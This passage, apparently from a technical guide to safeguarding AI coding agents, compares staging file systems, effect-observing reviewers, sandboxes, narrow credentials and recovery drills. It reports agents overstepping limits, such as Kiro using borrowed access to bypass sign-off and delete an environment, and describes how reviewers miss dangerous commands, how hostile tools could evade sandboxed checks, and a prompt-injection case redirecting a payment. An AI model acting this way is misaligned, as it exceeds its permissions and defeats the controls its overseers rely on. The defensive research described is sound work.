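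The scope statements in the experiment were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answers. Nobody has tested what happens when a user forgets a condition or gets one wrong. Users may also be reluctant to set limits in advance. Yan's participants had that option but mostly chose to let the assistant ask. The zero in 384 runs therefore applies only to complete, correct statements on these tasks, and ordinary users will probably do worse.

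### When the command hides its effect

A scope statement cannot help if the reviewer cannot tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that deletes only temporary build files in one project, while a command with the same name in another project also deletes the source code. What the command deletes depends on a file that it reads.

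The test used 102 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless version of the same tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the harmful tasks still ended in damage, compared with 71.6% without any approval step. The reviewer inside Claude Code was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's default model, so the exact figure may not apply to an ordinary installation. Any reviewer would face the same difficulty, though, because it can't distinguish two identical commands from their text.

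Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project without network access. It then shows the reviewer which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it tried to open. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless commands. Without this evidence, the same reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. This approach suits local commands, but it cannot safely test a deletion on a remote service.

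### A request with and without a scope statement

The following example adapts the artifact task from Yang and colleagues, with invented names and numbers. An engineer called Alex asks an agent to "delete the stale experiment artifacts for tickets 410 to 418". The agent searches a shared store and finds three that fit:

- `dev/alex/auth/run-41`
- `dev/priya/auth/run-42`
- `staging/alex/auth/run-43`

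The agent proposes a command that deletes all three artifacts, and the reviewer compares it with the request. All three are stale and fall within the ticket range, and nothing in the request excludes Priya's work or the staging environment. The reviewer may well approve, as it did for a colleague's artifact in the original case.

Suppose Alex adds one sentence: "Delete only artifacts in dev that are owned by alex and belong to auth." The agent can then filter its list and propose deleting only `run-41`. If it still includes `run-42`, the path shows that the artifact belongs to Priya, and Alex's instruction gives the reviewer a reason to block the command. Alex does not need to know in advance which artifacts the agent will find, because the instruction sets conditions rather than listing files.

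For the branch request, the programmer could similarly write, "Delete only branches on this machine that I created, and keep main." If the same limit applies to every task, the programmer can put it in the project's instruction file, which both Claude and its reviewer read.

The sentence works less well if the command identifies each artifact only by number, since Claude Code's reviewer would not receive the search results that list the owners. A team can fix this with a hook that runs after each tool call, looks up the owner and adds it to a field that Claude Code passes to the reviewer.

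## Making actions reversible

An approver that decides before a command runs has to guess at its effects. Alternatively, the agent can work on a copy of the files, or on a staged version where every change is provisional, and the approver can decide afterwards whether to keep the result. If the agent deletes a file by mistake, little is lost beyond the time it takes to discard the change.

### How YoloFS stages an agent's work

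Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS in response to the file damage they had found in public reports. It is a Linux file system that sits on top of the computer's ordinary one. YoloFS presents the whole disk to the agent's commands but prevents them from reaching the real files directly.

When a command changes a file, YoloFS writes the new contents to a separate store and leaves the original alone. A map records where each changed path's current contents are, or that the path no longer exists. If the agent deletes `notes.txt` and edits `app.py`, the map marks `notes.txt` as absent and points `app.py` to the edited copy. The agent sees only the edited `app.py`, while the real folder still holds both originals. At the end of the session, the user reviews the net changes and can commit them to the real disk, discard them or leave them staged. The agent cannot commit or discard them.

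Discarding a whole session because of one bad command would waste the rest of the work. YoloFS therefore takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake, and the user can see later what happened.

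Staging cannot undo a read, such as an agent seeing a password, so YoloFS also has access rules for paths. The user can allow access to a path, deny it, make the path read-only, or have YoloFS ask before any access or only before writes. A folder's rule covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule exists. When a command needs permission, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can save an answer as a lasting rule or change a rule at any time, so nobody has to predict every file a task will need.

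With the malicious library described earlier, YoloFS would stop the build script when it tried to read the user's login key and ask the user for permission. The user would see a request to read a private key instead of an ordinary build command. The script's change to the shell's settings would exist only in the staged version. After the command, the agent would see both events in the summary, return to the previous snapshot and choose another library.

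### Hidden damage and routine work

Zhong and colleagues first tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary tool, such as a code formatter, also damaged the project. Some tools were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs without source code. The researchers did not tell the agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, to look for damage.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in eight of the 11. For example, after a tool for checking code style deleted two files, the agent judged this unusual and undid the deletion. In the remaining three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour.

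Those three sets of changes were still waiting for review, so a user could have rejected them. But no users took part, and a real one would have had to spot, in a list of changes, a problem the agent had already explained away. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much easier to notice there than after a build that touches thousands of files. The test still shows that an agent will often repair damage once it can see it.

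The second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying, searching or deleting. An interruption is any point where the agent cannot continue until the user acts.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

Nearly all the reduction in prompts compared with plain Claude Code came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS produced none and Claude Code produced 0.8 per task. Codex did equally well with its sandbox, so the reason to prefer staging is not fewer prompts but that the user can still discard staged changes, whereas a sandbox lets the agent ruin the project folder. The prompt count excludes the final review, which takes the user's time but does not hold up the agent.

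YoloFS causes little slowdown. It read and wrote files about as fast as the ordinary Linux file system, and committing more than 100,000 files after work on the Linux kernel took an extra 3.5 seconds.

### Judging a command by its consequences

YoloFS relies on the agent to notice harm during the session and on the user to notice it at the end. Caper, the system from Wu and colleagues that shows a reviewer what a command did, gives this job to a second model after every command:

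1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, records what the command asks the kernel to do, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record, typically from about 60 kilobytes to one, into a report of changed files, reads of protected files and attempted connections. For small text files the report includes the changed lines.
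4. The reviewer compares the report with the user's request. If it allows the command, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the user asked for a database migration and specified a command that would also delete three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer refused the command and gave a reason. The agent then read the script, made a backup and ran only the migration, which left the tables intact. Explaining a refusal can therefore help the agent complete the task without losing data.

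Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on two sets of tasks. The first set, SABER, has 682 tasks in which a legitimate request can lead to harm such as a leaked credential. The second is the 102 hidden-damage tasks mentioned earlier, which extend the YoloFS tests. Among the six systems, CARE applies fixed rules and passes unclear cases to a model, while TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models that judge text for safety.

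| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-damage tasks ending in harm | Hidden-damage tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 15.7% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 17.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% |
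| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% |

The cleanest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same reviewing model. Letting the reviewing model see the effects of actions reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-damage tasks. On SABER, where less of the harm is hidden inside a tool, harm fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%.

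Running the command also worked better than having a model read the relevant files and predict the effects. Observing the effects almost eliminated the blocking of harmless commands, while predicting them did not reduce it, because the predictions left the reviewer uncertain and it refused when in doubt. The predictions did reduce harm on the hidden-damage tasks to 3.9%, lower than with Caper's observations.

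The YoloFS row needs some care because Wu and colleagues rebuilt only the part that the agent uses, without the access rules, and ran it with a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash. They scored the staged files before any user could reject them, so 35.3% is the share of sessions that would have handed the user damaged files. The agent went back at least once in 66 of the 102 runs, and only three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it never went back. These results are close to the eight in 11 of the original test, and they suggest that an agent misses roughly a third of the damage it causes even when it has a list of changes. A separate reviewer is therefore worth having to look for the damage the agent misses.

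Caper adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a refused one, on top of about three seconds for the reviewer's decision. A larger limitation is that a rollback restores only the container's files. If the network were open, a command could send data out before the reviewer saw anything. Downloads from approved sites are less of a problem because they stay in the container and a rollback removes them. A hostile tool could also run harmlessly under Caper and do its damage on a later run outside it, or spread the damage over several innocent-looking commands. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapts in this way.

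### When a simpler tool is enough

Both systems are research software. Ordinary tools can do much of what they do, as long as the user knows each tool's limits.

| Tool | Enough when | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's rewind command | The agent changes files only with its built-in editing tools | Changes by shell commands and most sub-agents |
| Version control | The user commits everything first, and the agent cannot rewrite the history | Files outside the project and files git ignores |
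| Backups | Losing the work since the last backup is tolerable | Anything newer than the backup |
| Folder with deletion disabled | The agent only adds or edits files | Overwriting |
| Delayed deletion | Somebody will notice the loss before the delay runs out | Disruption until someone restores the data |
| Spending hold | The purchase can wait for a person to release it | Purchases that must go through at once |

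Claude Code's rewind command can undo only some of an agent's changes. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user message, and pressing Escape twice at an empty prompt opens a menu for returning to one. But it does not track files that shell commands change, so rewinding would not have restored the home directory that one agent deleted. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control as well.

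Version control doesn't protect everything. Git can't restore the files it ignores, which often contain passwords or large data sets, and it stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent may be able to delete. Keeping a second copy on a server that blocks history rewrites protects against that deletion. The agent's credentials shouldn't give it access to backups either, and someone should have tested restoring one.

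The no-deletion folders in Anthropic's Cowork suit filing and drafting, but they should also keep old versions of files. An agent that can write to a file can usually replace everything in it, and overwriting was slightly more common than deletion in the 290 reports. At PocketOS, delayed deletion would have been enough if the agent's token could not end the delay early, because the company discovered its loss well within the 48 hours that Railway now allows. For payments, a small pre-approved budget can cover purchases that are cheap to cancel, and a hold can cover the rest.

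Restoring an old version can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent change a file, had someone else edit a different paragraph, and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's change. When both edits fell on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In git, an undo aimed at the latest commit removed a colleague's newer commit and left the agent's in place. Any automatic undo should first check whether somebody has changed the same thing since.

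### What nobody can take back

A harness can always return the agent's context to an earlier point, as Zhai and colleagues note, but it can only partly restore the outside world. Rewinding one without the other creates a new risk. If an agent emails a customer and the user then rewinds the conversation, the agent has no record of the email and may send it again.

When an action has effects outside the machine, the best remedy is often compensation, a further action that offsets the first. Zhai and colleagues trace the idea to work on databases by Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987, who split a long transaction into steps, each with a compensating step. For example, if a travel agent program books a flight and then finds no hotel, it cancels the flight. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires any rule that permits an action with outside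 effects to also specify its compensation, and requires explicit authorisation where none exists. This is useful because whoever writes the rule finds out whether a remedy exists before the action runs.

Compensating for an action does not fully undo it. The owner of a leaked token can revoke it, but cannot take back what a thief has already copied. Actions that expose secrets, send messages or pay money therefore need a check beforehand, such as a rule against reading the secret, a list of permitted recipients or a person's approval.

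Few tools can undo an agent's external effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and fewer still covered undoing external effects. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a tool for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. TaskVM labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and before a rollback it shows the user which steps it cannot undo. The "reversible" label does not guarantee a successful rollback, since TaskVM succeeded in four of the six trials that called for restoring a reversible change.

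The other approach is to delay the effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stages local changes in a shadow copy and holds messages and requests to outside services in an "effect outbox". Before releasing anything, it checks the whole task together, including which earlier results each message draws on. It can therefore stop a summary that contains a password from a log file, even if each step looked routine. In 45 test workflows designed to end in harm, an unprotected agent completed the harmful action every time. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows were built around the same kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other kinds.

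An outbox also works only for actions whose result the agent does not need yet. The agent cannot use a supplier's answer in its next step if its question to the supplier is still in the outbox.

### A task with both kinds of action

Suppose the manager of a furniture firm asks an agent to raise the catalogue prices by 4%, email the new catalogue to 40 shops and pay the printer's $600 deposit. The firm uses staged files, an outbox and a hold on payments.

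1. The agent edits the price spreadsheet and runs a script that produces the catalogue. The script also deletes last year's edition. The agent sees this in the list of changes, returns to the snapshot and runs the script with a different output folder. The manager never hears of it.
2. The agent writes the 40 emails, which wait in the outbox.
3. The agent orders the payment, and the payment service holds it.
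4. The manager reviews the changed files, the recipients, the attachment, the payee and the amount. The attachment turns out to be the spreadsheet, which includes what the firm pays its suppliers. The manager accepts the files and the payment but rejects the emails.
5. The agent attaches the catalogue instead. The harness asks the manager again, because an approval should cover only the exact message that the manager saw.
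6. The harness commits the files first and then releases the emails and the payment. If the commit fails, nothing has left the firm.

A week later the manager finds a wrong price for one chair. Correcting the spreadsheet takes a minute, and merging the correction keeps the changes colleagues have made since. The firm has to send the shops a second email and may have to honour any orders at the old price. If the $600 went to the wrong payee, getting it back depends on the recipient. If the supplier prices had gone out to 40 shops, the firm could only have asked them to delete the file.

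## Combining the protections and testing the result

A complete set-up needs a sandbox, limited credentials, rules, a reviewer and a way to undo changes. Staged files could let the furniture firm recover last year's catalogue, but it would also need a narrower bank login to guard against unwanted payments. The best version of each protection depends on what the agent needs to access.

### A developer working alone

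Suppose a developer uses Claude Code on a laptop to build a web application. The live application runs elsewhere, and the agent has no reason to touch it.

| Protection | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On for every project, with no retries outside it; Claude Code exits if the sandbox cannot start | A careless approval cannot lift it |
| Credentials | A read-only token for one repository; the developer pushes finished work by hand | The agent cannot delete anything on the server |
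| Rules | Deny access to password files; no blanket permission for interpreters | The sandbox does not cover the built-in file tools |
| Reviewer | Auto mode, including for sandboxed commands | The sandbox allows deletions inside the project folder |
| Undo | A commit before each task, a push every evening, and a backup that the laptop's account cannot delete | The worst local loss is about a day's work |

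The developer should switch off retries in the personal settings file. According to Anthropic, a project's own settings, including those of a downloaded project, can then no longer switch them back on. The sandbox can also stop shell commands from reading the home directory outside the project. It can remove named environment variables, which often hold access keys, before a command starts.

Claude Code's sandbox has two approval modes. In "auto-allow" mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt. In "regular permissions" mode, they still go through the usual permission process, which in auto mode is a check by the reviewer. Regular permissions mode is slightly slower but gives the project folder some protection.

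The agent could still write faulty code that the developer later pushes to the live application. The main protection is reading the changes before each push, and it is easier to read one evening push carefully than dozens of permission prompts.

### A company whose agents touch production

Now suppose a company uses agents to investigate and repair faults in production, the live systems its customers depend on.

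| Protection | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A new virtual machine for each task, with a network allowlist that only administrators can change | No user or reviewer can lift it in the middle of a task |
| Credentials | A separate identity for each agent, with read access to production; a short-lived token for one service once an engineer approves a change | A mistake in one task cannot spread to every service |
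| Rules | Allow inspection commands; deny direct changes to databases; send all other changes through the company's deployment system | The deployment system tests each change and can reverse it |
| Reviewer | An automatic reviewer for routine actions, an engineer for every change to production | Few changes need the engineer, who can give each one proper attention |
| Undo | Gradual release with automatic return to the old version, delayed deletion, and backups in a second account | Customers may notice a fault before the staff do |

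The separate identity matters because an agent that uses an engineer's login also gets the engineer's exemptions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro received an engineer's elevated access when assigned to fix a bug in December 2025. That access let it bypass the rule that two people must sign off on production changes. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

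OpenAI enforces several of these choices on its own staff through settings that users cannot override. Codex can run only in its read-only or workspace-writing sandbox modes, not with full access. Command rules let it list and describe the company's running software and read that software's logs without asking for approval. Logins stay in the operating system's protected store and work only with the company's workspace.

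The company should also set deny rules for private files centrally. The University of Vermont guide explains that users can widen what sandboxed commands may read, but cannot override a managed deny rule for Claude's own tools.

### What the cyber agencies ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is stricter than either set-up. The agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would do, or whether a low-value process could be dropped.

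For organisations that go ahead, the agencies' main requests are:

- Give each agent its own identity, the fewest rights its task needs, and credentials that expire when the job ends.
- Let designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, never the agent.
- Require approval where an error would be costly, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records.
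- Keep agents from writing to logs, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.
- Use several overlapping controls, and test how staff would detect, contain and recover from an incident.
- Start with little access and autonomy, and extend them only as evaluations justify it.

One of the agencies' examples shows why the rule about logs is needed. Someone outside the IT team asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its account allows it, which erases the record an investigator would need.

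Read literally, the guidance rules out the company set-up, since production is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive. Anthropic recommends this guidance in the same article that describes giving its own agents enough access to take down an internal service. A company that goes further than the agencies advise should at least begin with read access and wait for evidence before allowing changes. Requiring approval for all outgoing traffic also seems unworkable for a coding agent, which may contact dozens of sites in an hour. With an allowlist, people approve each destination only once.

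### A year of missed actions

Suppose the company's agents send 720 actions a day to the automatic reviewer, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and the reviewer misses 17% of those, the rate in Anthropic's launch test of auto mode. Over 250 working days, the number of dangerous actions that pass is

720 × 250 × 1/1,000 × 0.17 = 30.6.

The reviewer therefore stops about 149 of the 180 dangerous actions and lets 31 through, though the uncertainty in the 17% miss rate alone means that anywhere from 16 to 54 could pass. The 720 comes from the snapshot of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues published, which did not cover a specific period, and the rate of one dangerous action in 1,000 is a guess. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, three would pass.

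If the reviewer also blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, it wrongly blocks about 719 a year, or three a day. Only about one block in six is then correct. Staff who investigate blocks will mostly find nothing wrong, and may come to dismiss them as readily as users dismiss prompts.

The damage from the 31 depends on the other protections. Suppose that without them, 18 would damage the project folder at $200 each, nine would damage other files on the machine at $2,000 each, and four would damage production at $100,000 each. The sandbox prevents writing outside the project folder. The narrower token works only on a test system, where repairs cost $1,000.

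| What the action damages | Reviewer only | With the sandbox | With the narrower token | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder (18) | $3,600 | $3,600 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Other files (9) | $18,000 | $0 | $18,000 | $0 |
| Production, or the test system (4) | $400,000 | $400,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total for the year | $421,600 | $403,600 | $25,600 | $7,600 |

The reviewer makes the same number of mistakes in every column. To reach $7,600 without the sandbox and the token, its miss rate for dangerous actions would have to fall from 17% to 0.3%. In this example, the token saves far more than the sandbox because most of the money at risk is in production. The sandbox matters more for the lone developer, whose agent has no production access.

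The sandbox protects against an action the reviewer approves only if it stays in force after the approval. In Codex, the 720 actions were requests to leave the sandbox, so an approved action runs outside it. A company that relies on such a reviewer needs an outer boundary, such as a virtual machine, that stays in place after approval.

### When miss rates multiply

A designer might hope to reduce the 31 by adding another reviewer that also misses 17%. The chance that both miss the same dangerous action is

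P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Multiplying 17% by 17% is correct only if B misses 17% of the actions that A misses. The combined miss rate would then be 2.9%, or about five actions a year. If B misses 60% of what A misses, 18 pass. If B misses everything that A misses, all 31 still pass.

Two reviewers that read the same request are likely to share mistakes. A second model could easily mistake the same words for consent, as Anthropic's reviewer did in most of its examined misses. A harmful prompt that someone tricked the user into pasting would probably get past both. Using a different company's model may help with errors of judgement, but not when both models lack a relevant fact.

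The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The use of several agents calls for caution because their agreement is worth much less if they run on the same model and see the same text.

Layers can also fail together when they share a setting. In Claude Code, allow rules also cover retries outside the sandbox, so one line in a settings file can remove the prompt, the reviewer and the sandbox for a command. Kiro's borrowed access likewise bypassed both the limit on its rights and the requirement for a second person.

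Repeated tests of one layer are not independent either. *Ajar*, a benchmark, tests a defence on many tool calls from each task, and the defence often judges them all by one policy written for that task. A single mistake in the policy can therefore cause errors on many calls. To account for this, *Ajar* estimates uncertainty by resampling whole tasks instead of individual calls. The company's 31 misses could cluster in the same way, with one misunderstood phrase causing ten of them in an afternoon.

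Multiplying the layers' miss rates is more reasonable when the layers use different information and work by different means. For example, a kernel that checks file paths is unaffected by how persuasive a request was. Even then, the sandbox has no single miss rate to multiply. It blocks nearly every write outside its folders and none inside them, so the protection it adds depends on how many of the reviewer's misses are writes outside those folders.

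The company can measure this by testing the next layer on actions that one layer missed, but it needs many of them. Anthropic's launch test produced about nine misses. If a second layer stopped all nine, its true miss rate on such actions could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

### What restrictions cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much work agents lose when an operating system restricts them. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, three times at each of three levels:

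- At the open level, the agent had administrator rights, full network access and a writable disk.
- At the middle level, it lost only its administrator rights.
- At the strict level, it could also reach only 205 approved domains and write only to its working, temporary and cache folders.

The agents had no information about the restrictions beyond the ordinary errors they caused. Every combination succeeded less often at the strict level than at the open one, with losses ranging from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. The cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the largest rise, so it mostly kept succeeding by spending more.

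Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, and about three-quarters of that drop came from removing administrator rights alone. The share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share with wrong solutions rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Agents rarely stopped early, and that rate barely changed.

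Davidovich and colleagues ran the benchmark's own solutions under the strict policy before testing any agent, and the results largely predicted where agents would have trouble. On the 50 tasks where those solutions still worked, agents' success rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company can do the same check by running its usual build, test and release procedures under the new restrictions. Each failure shows a permission to grant narrowly or a task to keep away from the agent.

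The study measured how much the restrictions reduced performance, but not how much harm they prevented. A loss of seven points may be well worth accepting for an agent near production, but is harder to justify for one working on a disposable copy.

### Privilege left open

*Ajar* measures how much unnecessary access a defence would allow, whether or not an agent tries to use it. The researchers built 10,471 tests from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. In one task, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. The agent needs a tool to make that change, but an attacker has planted an instruction to use the same tool to redirect a different payment to the attacker. A defence that checks only the tool's name must either allow both calls or block both.

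Each unneeded call *c* gets a weight *w*, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or outsiders. The leakage score is

Σ w(c) over unneeded calls that the defence allows ÷ Σ w(c) over all unneeded calls.

A defence scores 2/29, or 0.07, if it allows two stray reads and blocks one transfer, and 27/29, or 0.93, if it blocks the reads and allows the transfer. The table gives results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions. "Permitted calls" are ones the task could legitimately use, and the last column compares all five defences on the same sample of them.

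| Defence | Leakage | Fall in completed tasks (percentage points) | Permitted calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.30 | 3.4 | 1–3% |
| AC4A | 0.11 | 35.1 | 29% |
| Progent | 0.10 | 0.0 | 13% |
| CaMeL | 0.09 | 21.6 | 32% |
| Permission Assistant | 0.08 | 11.3 | 5% |

Auto mode interfered least with permitted calls but left the most open. Its leakage score was not far below the 0.36 of a plain list of allowed tool names, partly because auto mode blocks what looks dangerous, while the score penalises anything the task did not need. The result also supports giving the company's agents narrow tokens, because an automatic reviewer will not reduce their access to what each task requires. The leakage scores of the other four are too close to rank, and AgentDojo's office and banking tasks are not what auto mode mainly handles. The researchers' own rules, rather than AgentDojo's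 checks, determined 73% of the labels.

AgentDojo's standard attack failed against the researchers' agent even without a defence. A company that tested its set-up with such an attack might conclude that its defences had worked when the attack would have failed against the model alone. Testers therefore have to send forbidden actions directly to each control to check that it blocks them.

### Trial actions, false blocks and old permissions

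Davidovich and colleagues checked their restrictions before every run with three kinds of harmless trial. They attempted a forbidden operation directly, attempted it by another route, such as through a second program, and confirmed that permitted work still succeeded. If a required trial gave the wrong result, the agent did not start. The same kind of check suits both set-ups.

| Harmless trial | Expected result |
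|---|---|
| Ask the agent to create an empty file in the home directory | The sandbox refuses |
| Ask it to open a harmless website that is not on the allowlist | The proxy refuses |
| Use the agent's token to rename a dummy record that staff have placed in production | The service refuses |
| Ask it to delete an empty test branch on the server | The harness refuses, and so does the server when someone sends the request directly |
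| Ask it to run the project's tests and commit a change | Both succeed |

A refusal proves only that one layer worked. If the harness blocks the branch deletion, the tester still doesn't know whether the token would allow it. The tester should try each layer separately, in a test copy of the system with the others turned off. In Claude Code, the tester should also decline any offer to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. The company should repeat the trials after every update, since defaults change.

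To measure false blocks, the company can run a week of ordinary work and have someone judge whether each block was correct. At the assumed rates, it should see about three false blocks a day. If it sees ten a day, the rules probably do not fit the work, and staff will soon look for ways around them.

Checking approved actions at random is a poor way to find dangerous ones that the reviewer missed. Only about one in 5,900 would be such a miss, so a person who read 200 a week would probably wait months to find one. Testing the reviewer on trial actions with known answers gives a result the same day.

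Permissions also need regular review because old ones remain after they are no longer needed. Anthropic recommends checking them with Claude Code's `/permissions` command, and companies can use a hook to record or block changes to the settings during a session. It is sensible to delete any permission that nobody can explain. If it turns out to be necessary, deleting it usually just adds one more prompt. Companies should also compare their list of approved agents with those actually running, and revoke the credentials of any that are not on the list.

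The company's logs should include the events that OpenAI logs from Codex, as well as how many actions the agent took after the last human input and whether a checkpoint came before any harm. Wang and colleagues found that neither of the two main public incident collections records the number of actions or whether there was a checkpoint.

### What the user can know, see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from those collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone. They conclude that what people could do about a failure depended on the agent's setup as well as its model. The checklist below turns their cases into questions to answer before an agent starts work.

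| The user must be able to | Question to settle beforehand | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Know | What can the agent do, and which rights will it carry into the next task? | A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 |
| See | What has it done, and what is waiting to run? | Claude Cowork tidied a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared |
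| Stop | Can a person halt it from outside the conversation, in time? | A telecom company's bot kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it |
| Undo | Will whatever the recovery needs survive the action? | A Google Antigravity agent clearing one project's cache deleted a whole drive partition, bypassing the recycle bin |

In 60 incidents, someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of these involved agents working largely alone. The counts cover only what people reported, so they don't measure how often such failures happen. About two-thirds of all the reported incidents involved systems with little autonomy, including ordinary chatbots.

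The checklist also needs a question about who else the agent could affect. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not put the customer back. The agent must therefore get the user's approval before any action that affects somebody else's booking, money or data.

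### Practising the stop and the recovery

Summer Yue could not stop her agent from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had deleted more than 200 emails. Both the developer and the company can find out in advance whether they would do better:

1. Start the agent on a long, harmless task, such as creating numbered files in a test folder.
2. Have someone stop it with only the equipment they would have on a weekend. Typing "stop" into the conversation does not count.
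3. Revoke the agent's token at the service and confirm that its next request fails. Check that sub-agents, scheduled tasks and queued messages have stopped too.
4. Delete a test record and restore it from the backup.
5. Give the logs to a colleague who did not watch, and see whether they can reconstruct what happened.

The times recorded in the drill matter as much as the results. If stopping the agent takes four minutes and it can delete 100 records a minute, the company must be able to restore at least 400 records. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene, so a drill for that kind of action should test the token's limits and the backup.

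## Mathematical limits on checking and confining programs

Trials and drills cover only the actions that someone thought to try. No checker can cover the rest by reading every command before it runs and always determining correctly whether it will do harm. Related limits apply to predicting who will end up with an access right, stopping leaks and filtering text. Each limit holds only under exact conditions, so several of the protections described so far are not subject to them.

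### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, while others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen for any given program and input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always do this in a finite time.

The proof assumes that a program H can always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D does the opposite of the prediction, running forever if H predicts that the program halts and halting if H predicts that it runs forever. When D is given its own text, H's prediction about D is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that H always works.

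Predicting harm is at least as difficult. For any program P and input x, one can write a script that first runs P on x in isolation and then deletes the user's home directory. The script does harm exactly when P halts on x. A perfect harm checker could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist either. This kind of argument is called a reduction, and a question is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly in every case.

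The same argument applies if the script leaks a password instead of deleting files. In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved more generally that every property of what programs do is undecidable, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, it is easy to decide whether a script contains a deletion command.

Even a very short script can be hard to judge. Suppose a script searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes the home directory if it finds one. A checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, to decide whether the script is dangerous.

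Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. It does not imply that any particular program is unpredictable, and it gives no error rate for the commands that agents run. It also assumes that programs can run for an unlimited time. If the harness stops every command after ten minutes, running a command for ten minutes in an identical copy of the system shows whether it does harm in that time. The real run could still differ if it received different input, such as a new reply from a server. Caper, which shows a reviewer what a command did, avoids this problem by cutting off the network and keeping the result of the trial run.

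### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

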